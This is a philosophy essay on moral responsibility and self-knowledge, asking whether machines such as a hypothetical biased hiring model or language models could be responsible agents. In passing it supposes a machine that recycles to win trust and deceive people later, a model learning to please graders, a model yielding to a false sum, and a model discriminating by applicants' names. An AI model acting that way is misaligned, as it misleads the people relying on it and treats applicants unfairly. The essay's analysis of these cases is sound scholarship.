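People seem to know their reasons fairly well when the reasons are explicit and respectable. But they often blame each other for motives that are neither, such as envy and prejudice. This causes trouble for anyone who accepts all of these claims:

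- A person is responsible for an act only if she knows, on that occasion, what moved her to do it.
- People often lack this knowledge.
- People are usually responsible for what they do, even when they are wrong about why they did it.

The work of Morris and his colleagues suggests that people are ignorant of their reasons less often than it seemed in 1977, but still often enough for the conflict to remain. In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), the American philosopher John Doris adds a worry that would remain even if people were usually right. Sometimes people act because of something they would not accept as a reason, just as no shopper would accept "it was on the right" as a reason for her choice. If people cannot detect such causes, it is hard to rule them out in any given case, and we could seldom be confident that a particular person knew why she acted.

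If we excused people whenever they didn't know their own reasons, we would have to excuse a bystander who doesn't realise that the presence of others is keeping him from helping a stranger who is having a seizure. We would also have to excuse a thief who stole to spite the owner but thinks he did it for the money, though not a thief who understood his own spite. It seems wrong for people to escape blame for theft because they lack insight into their own motives.

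Doris drops the requirement of self-knowledge. On his view, people act as responsible agents when their actions express their values, whether or not they can say accurately what moved them. A person's values show in what she pursues, plans around and defends over a long time, so one false explanation does not matter much. A woman who has nursed her father for years may think she does it out of duty when she really does it out of love, but her care still expresses what she values. Doris's view is harder to apply to the hiring officer, who defends fairness but acts with prejudice, because it is not obvious which of these expresses his values.

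A smaller change is to require only the capacity for self-knowledge. The thief can usually tell why he does things, so his mistake about the theft does not exempt him. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) gives some support to the idea that people have more of this capacity than they use. People busy with a task can fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene in front of them because their attention is elsewhere, and Morris suggests that they miss some of their own mental processes for the same reason. If he is right, the envious manager could have noticed her envy by attending to it.

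Morris acknowledges that there is very little direct evidence for this. If he is wrong, people may be able to discover some of their motives only the way a colleague would. That may still be enough for responsibility, since the manager can accept criticism of her envy however she learns of it.

Of the three claims, the easiest to give up is that responsibility requires self-knowledge on each occasion. Experiments support the claim that people often lack such knowledge. Rejecting the claim that they are usually responsible anyway would mean abandoning much ordinary blame, and the arguments Bilgrami and others give for the requirement are not strong enough to justify that.

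### Knowing the facts without knowing the motive

Neil Levy keeps a requirement of awareness but changes what the agent has to be aware of. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), he argues that she must be aware of the facts that give her act its moral significance, for example that somebody needs help. She need not be thinking about them at the time. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, explain that for Levy it is enough if the information is "personally available", which means two things:

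- She can retrieve it easily, without special effort, when any of a wide range of cues prompts her.
- It is already in use, in the sense that it is helping to guide what she does.

A driver who is lost in thought can meet this condition, because she knows where the pedestrians are, could say so if a passenger asked, and is steering accordingly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levy thinks consciousness matters because it is closely tied to the sharing of information across the whole mind. A sleepwalker doesn't meet the condition because, although she may carry out a complicated routine, most of what she knows and cares about has no influence on it.

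Levy's condition gives a sensible result for the bystander. The bystander can be to blame for doing nothing, even though he is wrong about what is stopping him, because he knows that someone is in trouble and that he could help, and he has these facts in mind as he hesitates.

The condition is more lenient towards the hiring officer. Levy would have to excuse him unless he is to blame for his ignorance, because he cannot easily retrieve the fact that makes the rejection wrong, whether that is his motive or his unequal treatment of similar records. Levy's condition also seems to excuse Randy for forgetting the bourbon, because his promise, though easy to recall, was not guiding him as he drove past the shop. People who think Randy owes an apology will find even this condition too strong.

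### The argument from parity

The human experiments weaken the objection that a machine could not be responsible for what it does because its explanations of its own behaviour are unreliable. The bystander is wrong about what influenced him, and we still hold him responsible. If a false explanation does not exempt him, it cannot on its own exempt a machine. Anyone who treats the two differently has to point to some other difference between them.

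A fair comparison also has to measure machines against the self-knowledge people actually have, not against perfect self-knowledge. *Worth the Weight* reports that, on choices between homes much like those in Morris's experiments, three recent language models described their own priorities at least as accurately as people did, though an older model did worse.

Parity removes an objection, but it does not show that any machine is responsible, since a machine might lack something else that responsibility requires, such as the ability to recognise moral reasons. It also applies only to agents that, like people, are sometimes wrong about themselves. If an agent could never find out why it did anything, even with help, those who require a capacity for self-knowledge would exempt it from responsibility. Levy and Doris would not have to exempt it for that reason alone, but complaints about its motives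 would be strange, because it could never recognise that a complaint was true.

The hiring officer is wrong about why he rejected one applicant but probably right about most of the others. But if the process that produces the hiring model's explanations had no connection to the process that produces its decisions, its explanations would be right only by luck. The patient was in a similar position when he explained why he chose the shovel, though he could correctly explain why he chose the chicken.

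## Whether responsibility depends on social practice instead

Bilgrami, Wolf and Levy disagree about what a responsible agent needs, but they all look for it inside the agent. Another approach starts with the people around the agent and explains responsibility in terms of what they are doing when they resent, thank or forgive someone. If this works, we might be able to tell whether an agent is responsible without finding out how well it understands itself.

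### Strawson's starting point

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson calls the two sides in the dispute about determinism "optimists" and "pessimists". Optimists defend blame and punishment as useful ways of regulating behaviour. Pessimists reply that a wrongdoer has to deserve blame, and that nobody could deserve it if determinism were true. Strawson agrees with the pessimists that the optimists have left something out, but he thinks the missing element is the reactive attitudes, not some special kind of freedom. People demand a reasonable degree of goodwill from each other, and in his view making this demand is the same thing as being prone to resentment and indignation when somebody disregards it.

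Someone who feels this way towards another person is taking what Strawson calls the participant attitude. He contrasts it with the objective attitude, which is to see someone as a person to be managed or treated. We can take the objective attitude towards normal adults too, for a while. A woman who is tired of arguing with her brother may start thinking about how to handle him, though he is as responsible as ever. So the fact that engineers take an objective attitude towards a hiring model doesn't show that the model isn't responsible.

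Strawson thinks we can criticise particular cases of blame but cannot ask for an external justification of the whole practice. He compares the practice to our habit of drawing conclusions from past experience, which we can refine but could not give up.

Strawson also considers what goes on inside the agent. He exempts someone whose behaviour makes no sense in terms of conscious purposes, "perhaps even to him". A psychoanalyst suspends some of her ordinary reactions to such a patient, and aims to help him until she no longer needs to suspend them. This exemption comes close to requiring people to understand their own reasons, but Strawson has in mind a much deeper failure than the hiring officer's. The officer's working day makes sense to him, even though he is wrong about his reasons for one rejection.

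### Fashion and colour

McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, distinguishes two common ways of developing Strawson's idea. On one, being responsible is like being fashionable. White knee-socks are unfashionable only because of current norms, and they would be fashionable if the people who set those norms approved of them. On the other, being responsible is like being red. We pick out red things by how they look to us, but some property makes them look that way, and in strange lighting everybody could be wrong about which things have it. Resentment would then be our way of detecting responsible agents, and we might discover that we had been resenting agents who weren't responsible.

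If responsibility depended only on social practice, a machine would become responsible as soon as our norms allowed people to blame it. But some societies have put animals on trial, and it is hard to believe that a rat was responsible for its conduct in one century but not the next. A defender of this view could reply that these trials seem absurd to us only because we have absorbed our own culture's norms. That reply is consistent, but it implies that a whole society can never be wrong about whom it blames.

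Michael Smith (not the Smith who defends answerability) makes a related objection to Strawson. In his essay *Gary Watson*, he argues that we can say it is correct to hold people responsible when they *are* responsible, instead of explaining their responsibility by our practice. This fits the case of the envious manager. The man she dismissed resents her because she wronged him, and she would have wronged him even if everyone in the company thought managers were above criticism. But if Smith is right, we still have to ask what responsible agents are like, and our practices are at best evidence about that.

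### Learning by being blamed

McGeer agrees that responsible agents need a capacity to recognise and respond to moral reasons, but she thinks philosophers have misunderstood what kind of capacity this is. They tend to treat it like the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass occasionally survives a fall, and we put this down to chance. If a person's failure to respond to a reason were like that, it would be a glitch, and they would hardly deserve blame. We might say they were lazy, but then we would have to ask whether they could have overcome their laziness, and if so, why they didn't.

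McGeer suggests that the capacity is more like a skill, such as speaking a language. People need practice and feedback to acquire and maintain a skill. In the case of moral reasons, the feedback has to come from other people, and much of it is praise and blame. Suppose Anna goes to her concert and breaks her promise to look after her sister's children. By resenting this, her sister calls on Anna to see what she did, regret it and do better. If Anna is sorry, her sister may forgive her, and Anna will be more alert to such claims in future. Or Anna may be indignant in turn, because her sister always assumes that Anna is free. They will then have to argue about what they owe each other, and either might learn something.

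On this view, blame helps to create the capacity it presupposes. For example, a father who asks his three-year-old how she would feel if someone bit *her* is talking to her as if she could already see the point, and this helps her to see it. Strawson says that parents constantly shift between training a child and treating her as a responsible person, and that this treatment starts as a rehearsal and gradually becomes genuine.

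Vargas (2013), in *Building Better Beings*, uses a similar idea to justify the practice as a whole. On his "agency cultivation model", a system of praise and blame can be justified by how it supports people's agency. This improves on the view of Strawson's optimists, because the aim is to make people sensitive to moral considerations and not just to make them behave. As McGeer notes in *Building a better theory of responsibility* (2015), Vargas also requires responsible agents to be able to detect moral considerations and respond to them, so the usefulness of blaming someone isn't enough to make them responsible.

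McGeer thinks that to be responsible, an agent need only be open to the influence of reactive attitudes "experienced as a form of moral address". In her view, "You could have done otherwise" is mainly a way of urging someone to do better, and wrongdoers deserve blame in the sense that they deserve the feedback they need.

This account of desert is hard to accept. Anna's sister is complaining, not trying to teach Anna anything. Her resentment would be just as fitting if Anna had moved abroad and the two were never going to speak again, though Anna would learn nothing from it. McGeer could reply that Anna still has the ability to learn. But then the resentment is fitting because of how Anna acted, given what she could understand, not because of any good it might do.

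### Extending the practice to machines

If responsibility depends on how people treat each other, perhaps they could extend it to machines. Tigard (2021) proposes in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* that they could in some ways. He relies on Shoemaker's distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability, which concern an agent's character, judgements and regard for others respectively. Gogoshin (2021) explains in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that, under this proposal, a machine with only one of these features could be responsible in that respect alone. For example, a hiring model that consistently marked down applicants with foreign names might be a candidate for attributability even if it had no regard for anyone.

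Tigard's proposal is more modest than it sounds, since he admits in a note that his ways of holding machines responsible depart from the robust responsibility we ascribe to natural agents. His follow-up, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), adds that AI is too different from human beings to be a candidate for the same sorts of responsibility. It is also unclear whether a consistent tendency amounts to a character. Susan Wolf points out that we can criticise a book for being frayed without blaming it the way we blame a person for being petty. To argue that the hiring model is more like the petty person, one would have to show that it holds people's names against them, and not just that its output varies with those names.

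Gogoshin claims, more boldly, that our practices track whether agents can comply with moral norms, not the reasons they act on. People cannot see each other's motives, and the explanations they give are unreliable. They seldom ask why someone did the right thing, so a man who helps a stranger to impress his friends gets the same thanks as anyone else. Gogoshin also thinks blame influences people mainly because it hurts. If a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house to watch the end of a match, the friend's resentment gives him a motive to keep his promises. But that motive is to avoid being resented, which is not why breaking the promise was wrong.

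Gogoshin concludes that we are, in effect, programming each other to follow rules. On this view, a robot that could reliably follow its society's moral rules would be as responsible as many people are. It would belong to the moral community, though not necessarily with the same rights. If this is correct, responsibility does not require any understanding of reasons.

The argument is right that people often judge motives on poor evidence, but it doesn't follow that they are judging something else. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever is still trying to treat the infection. In Gogoshin's own example, the friend becomes resentful after discovering the man's selfish motive. If the friend then learned that the man had stayed at the bar because another customer had collapsed, he would probably stop resenting him, even though the man had broken the same promise.

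The claim about compliance also has a strange consequence for a theory that is supposed to describe whom we actually hold responsible. Gogoshin holds that adults who constantly break moral norms lack the capacity to comply with them, even though other people treat them as responsible. A con man who cheats everyone he meets would therefore not be responsible, while someone who cheated only once would be.

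### Retraining and blame

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) find it hard even to understand what holding a robot responsible would mean in practice. Tigard cites a 2016 news report in which a mother said a security robot had injured her 16-month-old son at a shopping centre. She might well have been angry with the robot, but it is not obvious what she could have demanded from it.

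Gogoshin suggests that designers could build robots to learn from such anger through a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a negative reaction makes the behaviour that caused it less likely. This might make shopping centres safer, but it differs from blame because it works whether or not there is a good reason for the change. Engineers can reduce a hiring model's bias by penalising it for rejecting foreign names, but the same procedure would increase the bias if they rewarded those rejections. Someone who blames the hiring officer gives him a reason to act differently, and he can dispute it. If he shows that he never saw the file, for example, the person blaming him should withdraw the complaint.

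People also influence each other in ways that resemble retraining. Parents give toddlers stickers for sharing, and some adults are honest only because they are afraid of getting caught. But we don't usually think that a parent who gives a child a sticker has explained why the child should share.

Language models make the contrast less sharp, because people can complain to them in words. If the rejected applicant told the hiring model that her name should not have counted, it might output an apology and invite her to an interview, without any retraining. But Strawson points out that asking for forgiveness partly means repudiating, for the future, the attitude one has shown. If the model then rejected the next applicant for having a foreign name, it would not seem to have repudiated anything.

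Some philosophers think blame makes sense only if its target can respond to it in the right way. According to Coleen Macnamara, whom Gogoshin discusses, the right response is to feel guilty and express that guilt by making amends. Gogoshin concedes that robots in the foreseeable future cannot feel guilt, and that blaming them could therefore leave a "blame vacuum", in which victims get no satisfaction and have nobody to forgive. Gogoshin replies that we already face this problem with some people, such as those struggling with addiction, and proposes institutions that could make amends on behalf of agents who cannot.

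Such institutions might help victims, but they would not show that the agents were responsible. When a toddler breaks a neighbour's window, her parents apologise and pay for it because she can't. But Macnamara's requirement may be too strict. A woman who is too depressed to feel much could still see that she had let a friend down, admit it and put it right. Most friends would accept this, so a machine might not have to feel guilt to respond to blame.

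### Letting people off

Holding machines responsible is appealing partly because it might fill what philosophers call a responsibility gap. If a system learns to do something harmful that nobody intended or could have predicted, there may be no person who deserves the blame. But blaming the machine might also let off people who do deserve blame. Gogoshin acknowledges this danger of scapegoating, but replies that it is part of a wider problem with complex technology.

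A company that used a biased hiring model would have an incentive to say that the model made the decision. This would be a bad excuse even if the model were responsible, because one party's blame doesn't have to reduce another's. If a manager orders a clerk to shred evidence, both can be fully to blame. The company chose the model and could have tested it for bias by changing the names on a few applicants' files.

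So the danger of scapegoating is a good reason not to treat machines as responsible before we know that they are, though it doesn't show that they could never be responsible. A mistake would benefit the people with the most to hide. Victims could also be compensated without blaming a machine. Tigard mentions Helen Nissenbaum's proposal to make producers strictly liable for harm done by computer systems, which would cover cases where nobody was at fault.

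### What a complaint requires

Blame is partly a demand, but Hieronymi (2004), in *The Force and Fairness of Blame*, thinks much of its force comes from a judgement that someone failed to show proper regard for others. She agrees that it is pointless, and seems unfair, to make a demand of someone who cannot understand it. But if the judgement is true, its force cannot make it unfair. She compares the judgement with distrust. If a woman's upbringing has made her thoroughly unreliable, it may be unfair that she turned out that way, but it isn't unfair to distrust her.

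Blame involves judging that an agent disregarded someone and making a demand of that agent, and both require some of the understanding that the appeal to social practice seemed to avoid. An earthquake can kill thousands of people without disregarding them. To judge that an agent disregarded someone, we have to suppose that it has recognition, meaning that it takes some considerations as counting for or against what it does. Making a demand of an agent requires more, because the agent must be able to grasp what the complaint is about and change its conduct for that reason, which takes at least the beginnings of moral understanding.

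If responsibility depends on social practice, it still requires self-knowledge, but in a weaker form. The applicant can complain to the hiring officer even though the officer didn't know what moved him. But when a colleague shows the officer his past decisions, he must be able to accept that *he* made them and that it is up to him to put things right. If he could see them only as facts about a stranger, he couldn't take the applicant's complaint as addressed to him.

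McGeer is probably right that an agent doesn't need all of this before anyone starts to blame it. The father can talk to his daughter about biting before she fully understands, because she already cares what he thinks of her and can gradually learn why he minds. Talking to a machine this way would help it become responsible only if it, too, could learn from the content of the complaint.

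## Whether a machine could have reasons of its own

If the rejected applicant complains to the hiring model and it then treats the next applicant fairly, her complaint may have caused the change. Even so, several philosophers would deny that the model has any reasons of its own. Some think it would need feelings. Others think it would need a first-person point of view, thoughts that mean something to it, or values that did not come from its makers. If any of them is right, good behaviour alone would never make the model responsible.

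### Feeling and valuing

Himma says in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and tell right from wrong. He admits that neither condition mentions consciousness, but thinks it reasonable to suppose that both require it, because praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame.

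This reason is about the effects of praise and punishment, but blame can be fitting without affecting its target, as when we blame people who have died. Himma could reply that these people could feel shame when they acted, but then he would need to explain what the ability to feel contributed to the act.

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that only beings that feel can value anything, and only beings that value things can act for moral reasons. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. If you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it is hurting you, it will step back. But it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave. She thinks algorithms are like zombies in some respects, because they make decisions that affect people and feel nothing.

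Véliz adds that an algorithm can only follow instructions, which are at best a rough stand-in for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a robot not to hurt people might tell it not to make them cry, but then it would refuse to vaccinate children. The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser similarly argue that nobody can program a robot to make moral judgements, because nobody can write morality down as a set of rules. Semler replies that this is a problem with how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. Language models support her reply, since their developers do not write a rule for each situation. A trained model could still learn a poor stand-in, such as avoiding whatever its graders disliked, but so could a child with ordinary feelings.

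### Semler's argument

Semler argues that an agent could have all the main capacities for moral agency without any experiences. She accepts that it would need what philosophers call access consciousness, meaning that its information is available for reasoning and memory, but a philosophical zombie, which has no experiences, has that too.

Semler begins with intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Kaitlyn can believe that Switzerland is a country and take her passport to Zurich without the belief feeling like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing. An intention is more like a plan than a sensation. These examples show that conscious people have some mental states they don't feel, but not that something that had never felt anything could have them. The philosopher John Searle holds that genuine representation depends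 on consciousness. But Semler can reply that the most popular theories define belief by what it represents, how it shows in behaviour or what it causes, without reference to feeling.

Rodogno, another philosopher, thinks someone without moral emotions would not grasp what "wrong" means. He compares this with a blind woman who uses a device that measures light. She could say which things are red, but in his view she would not grasp how colours affect people's moods. Semler thinks this standard is too strict, since the blind woman can learn that blue calms people and even why. We also think about other people's pain without feeling it. A machine could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing pain is bad, and would be missing only what pain feels like.

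Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing what matters, taking it as a reason and adjusting one's conduct. In Semler's example, Aleks can walk home by a short path, where he would injure a bystander, or by a longer one. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the short path and take the longer one. Véliz thinks an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can "*feel* the pull of reason". Semler agrees that people often feel such a pull, but they also make decisions without it, and sometimes it draws them toward the wrong choice. If we learned that feelings had played no part in a woman's long series of sensible moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

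The last capacity is moral understanding. None of Hills's six abilities requires feeling, because all six are abilities to explain and infer. Semler adds that people understand harms they have never felt. For example, nobody knows what it is like for an octopus to suffer, yet we can see why it is wrong to hurt one. Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, but thinks this is because that person has felt other pains. On this view, an agent needs at least some experience to build on.

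Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative because her examples involve conscious people. But she doubts that a little experience could make much difference. Someone who has only ever been sad for an afternoon cannot work out from that what depression is like, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that they could. Anyone who requires a minimum of feeling has to explain why it would help so much, and why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough.

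Véliz could answer that a being that had never felt pain would know only that other people call it bad, much as a psychopath may know what others call wrong. But psychopaths do feel pain. They just don't seem to give other people's pain any weight when they decide what to do. Véliz says that feeling is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency, and cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. Human beings may come to care about each other through feeling pain themselves, but a machine might come to care in another way. Semler suggests that it could simply want others to be well off. If it reliably gave up its other goals to spare people pain, even when nobody was checking, it would be hard to deny that their pain was one of its reasons for acting.

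Gudmunsen argues that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency, because we are good at identifying moral agents without knowing who is conscious. An obvious reply is that we take other people's consciousness for granted, so Gudmunsen limits the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is uncertain. But we are also much less sure which non-humans are moral agents, so the premise that we are good at identifying them is weaker.

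Semler's argument is better, but it shows only that critics need to say what feeling adds, not that any existing machine has the four capacities. In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler denies that existing systems have them. She also thinks that a responsible machine without consciousness would be unsuited to some roles in the moral community. It could not share a victim's anger, for example, and Véliz points out that locking it up would not punish it, because it would not value its freedom.

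### Knowing that an act is one's own

The hiring officer can take up the applicant's complaint only if he sees that *he* rejected her. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think this kind of awareness is the real obstacle for machines. They see no difficulty in principle with the other things a responsible agent has to be aware of, since a machine can represent an act's consequences and alternatives, and can learn from feedback to classify acts as right or wrong.

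Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller illustrate the obstacle with Marta, who takes a COVID-19 test that changes the colour of an infected person's nose. The light in her room hides the change, so she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If Marta does not realise that she is the Marta he means, she knows that somebody is doing something wrong but not that she is doing it. They conclude that she is not responsible for going out infected.

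Their other example adapts an argument by the philosopher David Lewis. Two robots, C3PO and R2D2, share a room. C3PO names events out loud and R2D2 beeps. Each robot knows every fact about the room that one could write in a book, including that C3PO is the one naming events. Even so, C3PO might not know that *it* is C3PO. A name tag would not help, because C3PO would have to know that the tag was its own. For the same reason, a language model that outputs the word "I" has not shown that it represents anything as its own act.

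C3PO might try to find out whether it was C3PO by deciding to fall silent and seeing whether the naming stopped. If the naming stopped, it could infer that it was C3PO only if it already represented the decision as its own.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller leave the matter open because philosophers disagree about what first-person representation is. Some explain it by conscious experience. If they are right, the answer depends on whether a machine could be conscious, and we are far from knowing what would make it so. Sebastián has proposed that the basic form comes from the way living things keep themselves going, and he and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine could not do that. Others deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation, which would remove this reason for doubting that machines can be responsible.

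An example by the American philosopher John Perry suggests that part of the answer lies in how information connects with action. Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. When he realised that he was the shopper, he stopped and dealt with the bag in his own trolley. Suppose a hiring model is given a report that the system screening a certain company's applicants is rejecting people because of their names. If the model worked out that it was this system, and changed its own decisions, it would be doing what Perry did. Those who think the first person depends on experience would say that it had only imitated him.

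### Borrowed meaning

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be responsible because their outputs mean nothing to them. The argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts with a meaning of their own, and must be able to take its acts as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
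4. Language models have neither thoughts with a meaning of their own nor the ability to take their acts as their own.
5. So language models are not fitting targets of praise or blame.

Keshet explains what it is for meaning to be one's own by contrasting a thermometer with a woman who sees a dog in a yard. Her thought is about the dog, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. The thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. A thermometer that shows the wrong number is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks a language model's outputs, like the thermometer's reading, have meaning only because people interpret them.

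The third premise is not needed, since the conclusion follows from the others. The argument depends almost entirely on the fourth, which Keshet supports by describing how the models work. A model receives a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), calculates the probability of each possible next token, and picks one, usually with some randomness. According to Keshet, it learns these probabilities by predicting text that people wrote, and "sampling is not used during training". He concludes that it has learned patterns in language but does not understand what the words mean.

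The claim about sampling is true of the first stage of training, in which the model predicts the next token of an existing text, but not of the reinforcement learning that developers use to produce reasoning models, which Keshet explicitly includes in his argument. In a typical version, the model receives a maths problem and generates, say, eight attempts, sampling each token and building on what it has already written. A program checks the answers. If three are correct, the training procedure makes attempts like those three more likely and attempts like the other five less likely. The model is then learning from the results of attempts it wrote itself.

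This error doesn't defeat the whole argument. Keshet is right that picking a token at random is not making a choice, and using random picks in training does not turn them into choices. But sampling isn't evidence against choice either. Suppose the hiring model has a 98% probability of rejecting a file with a foreign name on it and a 4% probability of rejecting the same file without one. Chance plays only a small part in the outcome. If the model has anything like a reason for rejecting people, that reason will be in the calculation that produced those probabilities.

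Reinforcement learning matters more for the claim about meaning. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory that a system's internal states represent something when the system uses their relation to the world to achieve a result that some process has reinforced. This process can be natural selection or learning from feedback. Suppose a model has learned to track whether a quantity is positive or negative because attempts that did so tended to succeed. On Shea's theory, the state that tracks this could represent the sign whether or not a user interprets it that way. If that state was ever wrong, the model would have misrepresented something, as the woman does when there is no dog.

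If the checking program accepts certain faulty proofs, a state that seems to represent validity may only represent what the program accepts. Keshet could also object that Shea's theory explains how a state carries information, but not how it means anything *to the system*. But then Keshet's description of the mechanism no longer supports his conclusion by itself. We could describe a brain as cells signaling each other, without mentioning meaning, and it wouldn't follow that the person's thoughts had none.

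Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles. Keshet replies that producing the right outputs from the right inputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. This is true, but most functionalists also care about what happens between input and output.

Keshet's point about commitment is more persuasive. He says that a model may assert in one conversation that people should keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. But inconsistency alone doesn't show a lack of commitment. In the experiment with reversed questionnaires, over half the people argued for the opposite of a view they had just expressed. How a model responds when someone points out the conflict matters more, and we can't learn that from a description of how it picks tokens.

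Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, separates the question of commitment from the dispute about meaning. Leighton argues that language models are sensitive to the norms of language and take part in linguistic practice, but lack the capacity to own commitments and be accountable for them. This position is easier to defend than Keshet's because it allows that a model's apology could mean something in the conversation while denying that the model is committed to it.

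### Values that come from someone else

Even if a model could endorse its values, they might not be its own, because a company trained them into it. Gudmunsen argues that designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, though some kinds of design might allow it. He thinks the most promising way to create artificial moral agents is to let them evolve.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller are less worried. They argue that if determinism is true, people are not the ultimate source of their actions either, and can still be responsible. They also think a system that learns has enough independence, though it is modest, because its makers do not fully control what it does.

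It is not obvious why values that came from evolution would be more our own than values that came from a designer. We didn't choose the values natural selection gave us, even though nobody else did either. Perhaps the worry is that designers have their own purposes. A company might train a model to care about customers only as far as this keeps them spending. But parents sometimes raise a child to take over the family firm, and as an adult she may decide for herself whether it is worth running. Her values are plausibly her own because she can assess them and change them for a reason. Véliz denies that algorithms can do this, and gives the example of a killer robot that cannot become a pacifist after considering the harm it does. If a machine could do this, it would matter much less that someone had designed it.

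The daughter would assess the firm by standards she had learned at home, just as a model would use standards it acquired in training, since neither can start from nothing. A bigger difference is that a company can retrain its model whenever it likes. Merely having this power needn't undermine responsibility, just as the hidden fault in the steering of Fischer's car makes no difference while the driver happens to be turning right, but using the power might. If the company noticed that the model had started objecting to a policy and trained the objections away overnight, we would learn little about the model from its agreement the next morning. The same conclusion follows from Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that an agent's way of deciding be its own, at least until the agent has had a chance to take responsibility for the result.

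### Which entity would be responsible?

The applicant who wants to blame "the model" could mean the weights, a conversation, or the character. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and the same weights can run thousands of conversations at once. A conversation is one run of the model, with its own record of what users and the model have written. The character is the fairly stable set of values and manners that training produces. It shows up in many conversations, and developers may try to preserve it when they replace the weights.

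Weights do nothing until someone runs them, so blaming them would be a little like blaming a man's brain while he is under anaesthetic. The character looks like a better target, because resentment is a reaction to someone's attitudes, and a model's attitudes, if it has any, would be found in its character. But a character is a pattern that many runs can share. If two companies use the same character and only one of the runs rejects the applicant because of her name, it would be strange to say that both runs had wronged her.

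The conversation contained her file and produced the rejection, but it ends. If she complains the next day in a new conversation, the model may have no record of what happened. If someone shows it the record, then like C-3PO it has all the facts but no clear answer to whether the decision was its own.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller deny that identity raises any special problem for machines. They argue that whether an agent still exists matters for punishing it, but not for whether it was to blame when it acted. This seems right, and it means that a conversation could in principle be to blame for something even after it had ended. But a model can run in thousands of copies at once, which makes it unclear which copy should receive a complaint, and this problem doesn't arise with the hiring officer. A system that remembered its decisions and drew on them in later ones would be more like him. The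 most plausible candidate for responsibility may therefore be the model together with a continuing record of what it has done, since that system could have made the decision and could also learn from a complaint about it.

### A test for commitment

*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether a machine has commitments without first identifying its beliefs or showing that it is conscious. Fleig-Goldstein starts from Bilgrami's point that someone with a commitment may fail to live up to it but is prepared to do better. He looks for this readiness in what he calls meta-reflection, the capacity to keep doing as well as one can at something as one's limitations change, by switching strategies when the current one is no longer the best available.

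To test for it, a researcher chooses a goal, such as treating equal records equally, and an obstacle that makes it harder for the system to achieve, such as a misleading instruction or a shortage of memory. The researcher then adds or removes the obstacle and checks whether the system adopts the best strategy available.

Fleig-Goldstein illustrates the idea by comparing two vegans. One eats meat whenever she is very hungry and nothing else is available, while the other does so only when she is starving on a desert island. The second has the stronger commitment, because any situation that would make her lapse would also make the first lapse, but not the other way round. Not every pair of people can be ranked this way. If one vegan lapses only when a restaurant has nothing but meat and another only to avoid offending a host, neither commitment is stronger.

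The test can also distinguish two people who would both eat meat on the island. One thinks it is wrong but can't resist. The other thinks veganism has an exception for survival. More willpower would change only what the first person does.

Fleig-Goldstein thinks language models already have some weak commitments. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 often agreed, but GPT-4 kept answering 6. He takes this as a sign of a limited commitment to norms of rationality, and as evidence that reinforcement learning can produce commitments. By contrast, some image generators responded to requests for a room with no elephant by producing a room with an elephant, apologising and then producing another elephant.

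Fleig-Goldstein claims that meta-reflection is both necessary and sufficient for having a commitment. If it is sufficient, we could use it to identify commitments in machines, but that claim is open to several objections. A stream finds a new way downhill when someone blocks its path, so by this test it seems to be committed to going downhill. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this, but says that such commitments are weaker than ours and have more limited goals. Yet his own way of comparing commitments doesn't make the stream's weaker than a vegan's. A dam would stop the stream but not the vegan, and hunger might stop the vegan but not the stream, so neither commitment is stronger. The stream differs from the vegan in that it doesn't take anything as a reason, and the test does not measure that.

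The test also leaves out why a system pursues its goal. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a machine that recycled only to gain people's trust and deceive them later would have a real commitment to recycling, as part of a larger commitment to deceiving them. This makes sense as a claim about what the machine will do, but we would not praise the machine for recycling.

The test may also be hard to carry out. Fleig-Goldstein says that identifying a system's limitations is the greatest challenge. A researcher also has to know the best strategy, and this is easier in arithmetic than in deciding whom to interview.

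Fleig-Goldstein thinks our reaction to a failure should depend on the kind of limitation behind it. We excuse agents for limitations they could not reasonably overcome, and blame but forgive them for those they could. On his view, an agent that cannot improve enough, even after others point out its mistakes, is incompetent and not accountable at all. He acknowledges that this does not allow for someone who is competent but beyond reform, such as a con man who understands every complaint against him and carries on. His view, like those that worried Williams, therefore risks exempting the people who behave worst from blame.

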